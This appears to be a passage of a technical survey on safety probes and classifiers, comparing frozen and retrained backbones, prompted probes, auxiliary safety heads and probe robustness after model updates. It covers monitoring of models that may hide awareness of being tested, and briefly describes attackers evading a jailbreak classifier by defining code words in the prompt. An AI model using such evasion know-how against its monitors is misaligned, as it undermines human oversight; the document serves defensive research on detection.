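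In a harder test, researchers train the studied model on invented facts, such as the birthplace of a fictional person, then give the reader an activation from a sentence that only names the person. A reader that never learned the birthplace has to get it from the activation, and a plausible wrong answer shows that it guessed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that readers may fail when their knowledge differs from the studied model's, and that descriptions often reflect the reader's knowledge more than the studied model's. A reader may also fail because the studied model hadn't yet recalled the fact at that token and layer, which an ordinary probe trained on the same activations could check. In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the studied model, so researchers would have to make the copy before teaching the studied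 model the facts. Otherwise the verbalizer would have learned them too.

Some evidence for the autoencoders is hard to explain as guessing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt's only obvious hint, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. In another experiment, they edited a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added the corresponding change to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme in roughly half of the attempts, so the descriptions have at least some connection to what the model does next.

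The evidence is less clear for detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so, which is one of the most important uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being tested. This rule is sensitive to confabulation. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of each other, the rule would count 39% of transcripts as showing awareness from these mistakes alone.

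The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use, and it fell when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. Both comparisons change the text, so a model that read only the text might produce the same pattern. The measure also moved as predicted when the researchers shifted Claude's activations directly to change its awareness of being tested. This shows that the verbalizer responds to the activations, but it doesn't show that Claude has the same suspicion without steering. Running a text-only model on the same transcripts, with the same counting rule, would show how much the activations add.

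## Frozen against retrained backbones

When a probe does poorly, a developer can retrain the backbone as well as the head. This often raises the score, but a higher score doesn't show that the original representation was poor or that retraining improved it. Retraining the backbone makes many more weights adjustable, and the retrained layers may be working as a larger head.

### From a prompt to a separate classifier

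Intermediate arms help to distinguish these explanations. The ones below run roughly from the least training to the most.

| Arm | What training changes | What else usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Nothing | The model reads an extra instruction, which takes some computation |
| Linear probe | One weight per activation entry, plus a constant | The detector now depends on labelled examples |
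| Larger head | Thousands to millions of weights in the head | The head may read many tokens where the probe read one |
| Low-rank adapters with a head | Small additions to many layers, plus the head | The model's own replies, unless the detector runs separately |
| Last layer retrained | One layer | The best learning rate, and one layer's extra computation |
| More layers retrained | A growing share of the backbone | The learning rate again, and more computation |
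| Separate classifier | Potentially every weight in another model | Size, pretraining, architecture and often the text it reads |

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to change a backbone. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training adjusts:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, then B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. However, they still hold 32 times as many as a linear probe on activations of the same width, and developers usually adapt several matrices in every layer.

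The text a detector reads can matter as much as its weights. Anthropic's original jailbreak defence judged prompts and replies separately, so attackers could disguise a harmful reply with code words defined in the prompt. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a replacement that reads each reply together with its prompt. This change cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half. A developer who replaced a prompt-only probe with a classifier like this could easily mistake a gain from the extra context for a gain from retraining.

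Even an arm with no separate head may involve training. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation straight after replying. This takes little extra compute because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

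These figures don't show what prompting alone can do, because Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments, first on examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Giving the same instruction to the version of Claude from before this training would show how much the training added.

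One experiment suggests that much of the ability came from something other than the assessment training. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of that training, Claude still caught almost as many cases of the omitted harm, according to 凤凰网. The share of violations caught also rose with model size, from about 16% in the smallest of four models to 96% in the largest. Larger models may represent harm better, but they may also be better at turning what they represent into a verdict.

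### One retrained layer at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues compared most of these arms on one task, detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions rewritten in various ways, some of them absent from training, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used successfully against a chatbot.

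For comparison, they retrained complete classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, the largest of which was the same size as the chatbot. The table uses their illustrative costs because the real ones are confidential. The scores are AUROCs with logarithmically spaced false-positive rates, and the retrained models' scores are averaged over three random orderings of the training data.

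| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the chatbot's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 0.1% | Below the extra-small classifier (0.6%) |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 0.1% | Between small (2%) and medium (9%) |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between small and medium |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About level with large (25%) |
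| Every layer retrained | 100% | Slightly above the last-layer detector |

They also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend. Any improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. In early experiments, the best learning rate had depended heavily on how many layers they retrained, so they made the rate inversely proportional to that number. Using the same rate throughout could have created or hidden a trend for reasons unrelated to the representation.

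The last-layer detector is in effect a very large head on a frozen backbone. It is most comparable to the linear probe that also uses an added question. The large gap between them suggests the linear probe missed information that the frozen layers already contained. Retraining more of those layers brought little or no further benefit.

But the gap reflects more than the head's capacity. The retrained layer starts from useful pretrained weights and can gather information from the whole prompt. The researchers also trained it by gradient descent to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not", but fitted the probes by logistic regression, with a regularization strength chosen in an earlier experiment.

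Similarly, the tie with the large classifier is a result about compute. That classifier has a smaller backbone, and the researchers pretrained each model on an amount of data proportional to its size. They note that small models trained for longer, or trained to imitate larger ones, could do better.

Validation loss would have been a poor way to choose among these detectors. The researchers measured it on the last 100 batches of training prompts, which the models had not yet trained on. The partly retrained models had losses as high as those of much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test. The researchers suggest that the larger backbone helps with prompts unlike the training data in a way that doesn't show up on similar prompts.

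Part of the mismatch could also come from comparing AUROC with loss. Suppose one detector gives every harmful prompt a probability of 0.99 and every harmless one 0.01, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an AUROC of 1, but their average losses are 0.01 and 0.51. Computing AUROC on the validation prompts would show how much of the mismatch comes from unfamiliar prompts and how much from calibration.

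A detector that uses little compute can also screen prompts for one that uses more. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as a full classifier and passes 5% of harmless prompts to it, the average compute on harmless traffic is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt. In the experiments, using a probe or a single retrained layer this way cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the full classifier alone, probably because the two detectors made different mistakes.

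None of the attackers were trying to fool these detectors. The human attackers had targeted newer Claude models and had no access to the detectors. A probe could be more vulnerable than a separate classifier, because it depends on the same activations the attacker is already manipulating. The later attacks on *Constitutional Classifiers++* targeted a deployed defence, but they tested probes and larger classifiers together, so the results don't show how well either would do alone.

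### Adapters for detecting made-up facts

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for names, dates and citations that a model had invented. A language model with web search supplied the labels. One detector was a linear probe that read each token's activations about 95% of the way through the network. The other used the same linear head and added LoRA adapters to all the layers below it. The table gives AUROC for two sizes of Llama.

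| Test | Linear, 8B | LoRA, 8B | Linear, 70B | LoRA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The adapters raised AUROC in all eight comparisons, usually by 0.03 to 0.05. The smallest gain came on mathematics, which wasn't part of the training data. On mathematics, the 70B detector with adapters caught 65% of wrong answers at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 69% for the plain probe.

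Unlike a probe, adapters can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing the KL divergence between the original and adapted models, which measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. With the penalty and the detection loss weighted equally, the 8B model's KL divergence was 0.0046 and the detector's AUROC was 0.890, which kept about nine-tenths of the gain over the linear probe.

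So better detection doesn't require much change in the model's behaviour. The adapters' contribution is less clear. They might create a distinction the original model lacked, or just bring existing information from earlier tokens to the token the linear head reads. An attention probe on the frozen model, with about as many weights as the adapters, would help settle this.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Detectors built on larger models did better, but the paper notes that identical LoRA settings also give a larger model more adapter weights.

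When LoRA detectors trained on one model's answers were tested on answers written by other models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a model's own answers. A detector can therefore do well by reading a text and judging its accuracy, without access to the activations of the model that wrote it. This limits what the detectors can show about a model's knowledge of its own errors.

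All the arms also learned from imperfect labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details. A detector with more capacity could score higher partly by learning to reproduce the labelling system's mistakes.

### Separate classifiers

A retrained backbone doesn't always beat a frozen one. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a moderation system for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts flagged). In a pilot on Singlish, the local variety of English, they compared three designs.

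| Design | F1, own test set | F1, Singlish benchmark | Training time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen OpenAI text embeddings with a small head | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on a large GPU |
| Snowflake's arctic-embed, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a small GPU |

The frozen design scored about the same as the LoRA design on one test and four points lower on the other. The two designs use different backbones, so we can't tell from these scores whether freezing helps or hurts, but they do show that a good frozen representation can compete with fine-tuning using a tiny fraction of the compute.

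Training the same type of head on six frozen encoders tested the representation more cleanly. On the Singlish benchmark, F1 ranged from 44.6 for arctic-embed to 88.1 for OpenAI's embeddings. The heads still differed slightly in size, because OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 entries and most of the others have 1,024. The encoders' ranking also depended on the test set. A Qwen encoder scored 87.2 on the researchers' own test set, ten points above OpenAI's embeddings, but only 61.4 on the Singlish benchmark.

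Fine-tuning probably helped arctic-embed. It scored 44.6 on the Singlish benchmark when frozen and 67.3 in the pilot when retrained. The two experiments used different training data, but OpenAI's frozen embeddings scored about the same in both, 88.1 and 85.8. Retraining may therefore matter most when the frozen representation is poor.

The training texts mattered even more than most of these choices. The same architecture had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both.

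Some separate classifiers also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which adds another factor to the comparison. To isolate this factor, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of the same backbone on the same 127,465 conversations, one to write a chain of reasoning before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict.

| Backbone | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
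|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large, with classification heads | Not applicable | 82.90 |

On Llama, the reasoning made almost no difference. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of up to 0.4, the 95% interval for the difference could extend about 0.9 points either way, so a small benefit is still possible. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, because part of that gap may come from how T5 generates text.

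GuardReasoner-1B, a published model trained to reason on the same conversations, scored 82.05, while ModernBERT, which doesn't reason, scored 82.90. ModernBERT also has a different architecture, newer pretraining and a different kind of head, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. Na concludes only that a small classifier without reasoning can be good enough on these benchmarks. ModernBERT costs about a hundredth as much to run.

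Na also argues that the reasoning model's verdict is fixed before it starts to reason. Sampling a new chain of reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. A linear probe trained on activations at the moment of the verdict also gave nearly the same answer when applied to activations from early in the reasoning. The sampling result is the stronger evidence, because the probe might only be detecting that the request is harmful, which early activations could reveal even if the verdict weren't yet fixed.

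### Adding a question before probing

A developer can change a frozen backbone's representation by changing its input. Tillman and Mossing call one version of this prompted probing. They followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, then trained a linear probe on the last token's activations. They tested the method on harassment, violence, factual errors and film reviews, using a version of GPT-4o.

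Prompted probes generally beat ordinary ones, especially with few labelled examples. With enough labels, both kinds of probe could also beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, by a large margin for factual errors. Combining a prompted probe's score with the model's answer did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

The comparison between prompted and ordinary probes changes the input format as well as the question. Ordinary probes read conversations in the model's usual chat format, while for prompted probes the researchers rewrote each conversation as plain text inside a single user message. They also didn't compare their probes with fine-tuning, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different, larger dataset, did as well or slightly better on the moderation tasks.

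David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added text is responsible. They appended one of seven suffixes of similar length to the unchanged user message. They trained linear probes on 12 of 13 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with no suffix, on the nine datasets that contained malicious prompts.

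| What the suffix says | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a yes-or-no kind of decision | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the message by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the message by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify it as A or B, with no definitions | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
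| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to answer A or B without defining either worked about as well as naming the real classes. David and Fomin conclude that the ranking of prompts improves because the model is asked to classify, whatever the criterion. However, naming the real classes helped the probe catch more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

The criterion does seem to matter, however. On Llama, the results of classifying by grammar and classifying by length differed by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the gain from the best suffix. On Qwen, where the probes were already close to the maximum, no suffix made much difference.

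David and Fomin recommend comparing a classification suffix with a neutral one, because any suffix moves the probe to a new token. Classification suffixes beat a neutral instruction to read carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons. On one dataset, the neutral instruction lowered Llama's AUROC from 83 to 63, which hid its benefits on other datasets and made classification look better on average.

Adding a suffix beat using none in 110 of 120 comparisons across attention probes, MLPs and two other pooling designs, although the best suffix varied with the head. This suggests that the suffix changes the representation in a way that many heads can use.

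### The same head at different depths

Reading a different layer also changes the representation without changing the weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*SafeSpec*, 2026) attached a safety head to Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. The head is a small MLP that scores each piece of a reply as the model produces it. They trained a separate copy of the head at each of five layers, keeping the other settings the same.

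| Layer | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 6% |
| 8 | 15% | 6% |
| 16 | 5% | 11% |
| 32 | 4% | 14% |
| 64 | 7% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the higher number of successful jailbreaks at layers 4 and 8 to safety features that aren't yet linearly separable there. The experiment doesn't test this directly. Between layers 8 and 16, successful attacks fell by ten points and refusals of harmless requests rose by five. The head at layer 16 might be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might just flag more requests overall at the same threshold. Measuring AUROC at each layer would separate these possibilities, and testing linear separability would require a linear head.

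The scores also depend on what happens after an alarm. The system goes back a step, inserts a reminder to check for harm, samples 20 continuations and keeps the one the head scores as safest. When Xu and colleagues instead had the system refuse the request after any alarm, 1% of jailbreaks succeeded, but the system also refused 73% of harmless requests. The head was therefore raising many false alarms, and the recovery steps were correcting most of them. Those steps could also hide differences between heads at different layers.

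### Retraining the last layer to locate a failure

If a fine-tuned network fails on unfamiliar data, the fault could lie in its representation or only in its last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows how to check this. One of its datasets contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background (water or land) matches the bird, so a network can do well by recognizing water.

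They trained a network on these images in the usual way. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on a smaller set in which the background no longer predicted the bird. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%. The network had learned features of the birds themselves, but its original last layer had relied too much on the background.

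Izmailov and colleagues later used this test to compare representations. They found that ordinary training often produced features about as useful as those from methods designed to prevent such shortcuts, and that architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

A developer could apply the same test to a fine-tuned safety classifier that flags harmless questions about explosives. If retraining the last layer on balanced examples fixes the problem, the backbone doesn't need to be replaced. If it doesn't, the backbone may still contain the information in a form that a linear layer can't read, or the balanced set may be too small.

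### How fine-tuning can distort features

Retraining the whole backbone can also make a detector worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data. Fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar images but 7 points less accurate on shifted ones.

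They explain this with a simple network that turns an input x into features Bx and computes its prediction as v · Bx, where v is the head. If the correct answer is y and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for B on one example is

(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

A training step on x therefore changes the features of x and of inputs that overlap with it. An input orthogonal to every training example keeps its original features. The head adapts to the changed features and may no longer suit the unchanged ones.

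How much fine-tuning changes the backbone depends on the error, v · Bx − y, which is large at first if the head starts with random weights. Training the head on the frozen backbone before fine-tuning everything makes this error smaller, so the backbone changes less. In the same experiments, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on shifted ones. Tomihari and Sato (2024) found that the method also works in language models because training the head first makes the head's weights larger, which reduces later changes to the features.

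Cunningham and colleagues found no such loss. Their fully retrained classifier scored slightly higher than the partly retrained ones, even though the test included unfamiliar attacks. This is possibly because their classifiers answered in ordinary words through their pretrained output layer, so they had no randomly initialized head to cause large errors early in training.

### An old probe on an updated model

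Developers often update a chatbot after they have trained a probe on it. If the probe then gets worse, the update may have removed the information it used, or only changed how the activations encode it. Let R₀ and R₁ be the representations before and after the update, and h₀ and h₁ the probes trained on each. The total drop splits into two parts:

S(R₀, h₀) − S(R₁, h₀) = [S(R₀, h₀) − S(R₁, h₁)] + [S(R₁, h₁) − S(R₁, h₀)]

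The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining the probe, and the second is the loss that retraining recovers. Suppose the old probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and a new probe reaches 0.89. Then 0.01 of the drop reflects information that a linear probe can no longer read, and 0.09 comes from using an outdated probe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured such drops for linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA. QLoRA combines the two by training adapters on a quantized model.

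| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan concludes that adapting a quantized model is especially damaging, but the averages aren't quite comparable. The LoRA row combines adapters trained for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the QLoRA row contains only a safety adapter. Comparing the safety adapters alone would show how much damage quantization adds.

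The results also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal-information probes showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the tests on probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Some of the adapters had been trained to remove personal information from text, so they may have changed the features that the personal-information probes used.

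Across 42 cases, training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updates had mostly changed where the information was, and a linear probe could still detect it. A developer who saw only the old probe's score might have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model's representation of harm.

Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The old probe then takes the mapped activations as input. All 111 cases that needed repair met the study's lenient standard, which required a probe to regain at least half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as their original 0.855. Mapping the activations at random, or fitting the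 matrix to mismatched prompts, made the probes worse.

A linear probe can absorb the matrix A, just as it can absorb a rotation of the activations, because w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h. The repaired detector is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the updated model, with weights Aᵀw that the developer found without labelling new examples.

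## Auxiliary heads that change the model they read

Developers sometimes train a head alongside a model that is being trained for another task, such as answering questions or controlling a robot, and use the head's errors to update the model too. If the finished system is safer, the head's predictions may be catching harmful requests, or training the head may have made the model itself safer.

### Two losses and one backbone

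In joint training, the developer minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L_total = L_main + λ · L_head

For a chatbot, L_main is usually the next-token loss on example replies. L_head is the head's own loss, such as the cross-entropy for predicting whether a request is harmful, and λ sets how much it counts. Each training step moves the backbone's weights θ in the direction opposite to

g_main + λ · g_head

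where g_main and g_head are the gradients of the two losses with respect to θ. A stop-gradient removes the second term. The head still reads the activations and learns from its labels, but only the main loss changes the backbone. This differs from a frozen backbone, which doesn't change at all.

The head's gradient can help or harm the main task. With a small learning rate η, one step changes the main loss by about

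−η · (‖g_main‖² + λ · g_main · g_head)

Suppose g_main is (1, 0) and g_head is (−3, 4). With λ = 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the main loss rises. With λ = 0.1, it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the main loss falls, though more slowly than it would without the head. Whether a head raises the main loss can therefore depend on its weight λ.

### Five arms

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and adds a head that predicts harm. When the head is in use, the system refuses a request if the chatbot refuses it or the head predicts harm. The scores below are invented, and every arm refuses the same share of harmless requests.

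| Arm | Attacks refused |
|---|---|
| No head | 70% |
| Head behind a stop-gradient, used at run time | 80% |
| Head with gradients, used at run time | 88% |
| Head with gradients, then discarded | 82% |
| Head with gradients and shuffled labels, then discarded | 73% |

| Contrast | Points | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient minus no head | 10 | The value of the head's output on a backbone it hasn't changed |
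| Discarded minus no head | 12 | The whole effect of the head's gradients on the chatbot |
| Shuffled minus no head | 3 | The part that an uninformative extra loss also produces |
| Discarded minus shuffled | 9 | The part that depends on correct labels |
| Used minus discarded | 6 | The value of the head's output on the changed backbone |

The head's output adds 10 points to the original chatbot but only 6 to the changed one, probably because the changed chatbot already refuses some of the attacks the head would catch.

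A head that is behind a stop-gradient and discarded should leave the chatbot exactly as it would be with no head. Running this arm is a useful check for unintended effects of the head in the training code. For example, many training programs shrink all gradients when their combined size passes a limit, so a large gradient in the head can slow the backbone's learning even behind a stop-gradient.

The shuffled-label arm is harder to design. If each request keeps one random label throughout training, the backbone may memorise the labels, which could damage it in ways that a real task would not. If the labels change on every pass, the head has nothing to learn and the gradients are mostly noise. The head could instead predict something learnable but unrelated to safety, such as the length of the request.

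The arm with no head also needs its own learning-rate search. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) tested several extra sources of gradient for language models, including prediction losses at intermediate layers. Some helped when the ordinary model's learning rate was badly chosen, but none helped reliably after tuning and repeated runs. One method produced a small gain in a single step, but raising the ordinary learning rate by 10% produced a larger one.

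When researchers compare a new model with older ones, they can add the same head loss to all of them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for image classifiers that first predict concepts people can name, then use those concepts to choose a class. On a measure that summarizes accuracy as a person corrects the predicted concepts, the new model scored 84.5 with the head loss, and its strongest rival scored 83.0 without it. Adding the loss to the rival cut the new model's lead from 1.5 points to 0.5. When the loss was removed from both, the new model was 0.3 points behind.

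### SafeKey's discarded safety heads

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used auxiliary heads to make reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually beginning by restating the request. The next sentence tends to indicate whether the reply will be safe. In successful jailbreaks, the model starts working on the task in that sentence instead of raising a concern.

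The restatement often contained enough information for the model to recognize the attack. When the researchers showed a fine-tuned model only its own restatements from 148 successful jailbreaks, it judged 80.4% of the requests unsafe. All 148 requests were harmful, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly call a harmless request unsafe.

SafeKey adds two linear heads that predict whether the request is safe. One reads the average last-layer activation over the request and its restatement, and the other reads the average over the restatement alone. A separate training objective, query masking, hides the request and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement. The total loss is

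L_total = L_LM + 0.2 · L_heads + 0.2 · L_mask

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on 1,915 example replies. The researchers add the two new terms only after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with learning the replies. They then discard both heads, so any benefit has to come from changes to the model.

They tested each addition separately on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4o rated at the maximum level of harm, averaged over six safety tests.

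| Model size | Fine-tuning only | With the heads | With query masking | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6% | 18.5% | 24.8% | 17.8% |
| 8B | 23.2% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 17.6% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 11.1% |

The heads account for most of the improvement, lowering the rate by 6 to 7 points at every size. This figure compares models trained with a head that is later discarded to models trained without one, so it measures the whole effect of the heads' gradients.

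Some of that effect may come from the models refusing more requests in general. With both additions, they answered 4 to 7 percentage points fewer of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest than after fine-tuning alone. Zhou and colleagues don't report this figure for the heads alone, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in harm came from the models getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

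The researchers also included no arm with shuffled labels. They tested whether extra training could explain the benefit of query masking by adding more ordinary training on the key sentence, which barely improved safety, but they ran no equivalent test for the heads. They did change one head to read the average over the whole response, keeping the same labels, and this gave the worst safety of the versions they compared. An effect common to any extra loss is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

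The other missing arm would keep the heads and use them at run time, which would show whether they could detect attacks that still succeed against the changed model.

Zhou and colleagues trained a version with a stop-gradient, but compared only the heads' training loss. The loss stayed lower when gradients could reach the model, and they conclude that the heads strengthened the safety signal in the model's activations. But a head that can change its own input has far more adjustable weights, so it should be able to fit the training labels better. The comparison would be more informative on held-out requests.

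In the stop-gradient version, the researchers also switched off the next-token loss while the heads were training, which left the backbone fixed. In the ordinary version, the backbone kept learning from replies that contained safety reasoning, which could have made harmful requests easier to detect even without the heads' gradients.

The heads behind the stop-gradient barely learned to classify requests. This is surprising because linear probes usually separate harmful requests from harmless ones easily. The heads were probably undertrained. For the 8B and 14B models, five passes over 1,915 examples in batches of 128 come to about 75 updates, and the heads were active for only the last 30, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Fitting a logistic regression to the same activations would show how much information they already contained.

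### A larger effect from a similar head

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, also trained a linear safety head jointly with a reasoning model and then discarded the head. To get labels, they first trained a small text classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse. They then trained the head to reproduce that classifier's probabilities from the reasoning model's average last-layer activation on the request.

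They tested the head's contribution on one 7B model by setting λ to zero and keeping the rest of the fine-tuning.

| Training | Attacks not refused, StrongReject | Attacks not refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning without the head's loss | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the head's loss | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone stopped most attacks in StrongReject, which consists of direct harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, most of the improvement came when the head's loss was added to training.

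The head's loss also adds information, because its labels come from a second model. An arm that used the same labels differently, for example to choose which requests the model should learn to refuse, would show whether the improvement depends on a head. The fully trained model refused 11.4% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 4.0% before training. Chen and colleagues don't report that rate for fine-tuning without the head's loss, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as SafeKey's.

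### A stop-gradient in a robot policy

The head's gradients can also harm the model. *Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The paper adds a head that predicts where the gripper will next touch an object. The labels come from replays of successful demonstrations in the simulator.

In the main design, the head is behind a stop-gradient. A small learned connection, which the paper calls a bridge, passes some of the head's internal features to the part of the model that chooses movements, so the head stays in use at run time. The table shows success rates on the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark.

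| Arm | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Head with gradients | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Stop-gradient, bridge weights start at zero | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Stop-gradient, bridge weights start random | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

When its gradients reached the backbone, the head made the policy 7.6 points worse on average than having no head. Most of the drop was on Goal, where the robot must use the instruction to choose among several possible tasks. With a stop-gradient and a randomly initialized bridge, the head made the policy 3.1 points better. An and colleagues conclude that the head's gradients weakened the backbone's understanding of instructions.

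The 10.7-point gap between the two head arms is less precise than it looks. Each arm had one training run, and the arm with gradients came from a preliminary configuration of the same pipeline. That arm's four scores are all even whole numbers. The main comparison used 500 trials per part, which produces scores in steps of 0.2 points, so four even whole numbers would occur by chance about once in 10,000. The arm may have had only 50 trials per part, which would produce only even whole numbers and give the 62% on Goal a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

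Even so, that margin is too small to explain a 28.6-point drop. In other preliminary experiments, letting the gradients through cut success on Goal from 94% to below 32%. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that the gradients harm this model's performance, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers tried only one kind of head, and a smaller λ or a different loss might have avoided the damage.

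An and colleagues tested whether the policy used the head's features by replacing them with zeros at run time. In a version whose bridge started at zero, this changed almost nothing. The bridge had stayed very weak, yet that version had scored 4.2 points higher on Goal than the policy without a head. They attribute the gain to the head's effect on training. With one run per arm, it could also be ordinary variation between runs, especially since the same version scored 2.6 points lower on Long.

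In preliminary experiments with a randomly initialized bridge, zeroing the features cut success on Goal by 28 points. This shows that the policy depended on the features, but not that adding them had raised success by 28 points. The policy without a head scored 90.6% on Goal, only 5.6 points below the best version, because it had learned to work without those features.

Giving the policy the correct contact location as an extra image also lowered average success, from 94.0% to 88.3%, so accurate information about where to touch isn't enough to explain the head's benefit. No experimental arm keeps the head and bridge but removes or shuffles the contact labels, so some of the 3.1-point gain could come from the additional pathway and not from learning about contact.

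### Latents that barely affect the answer

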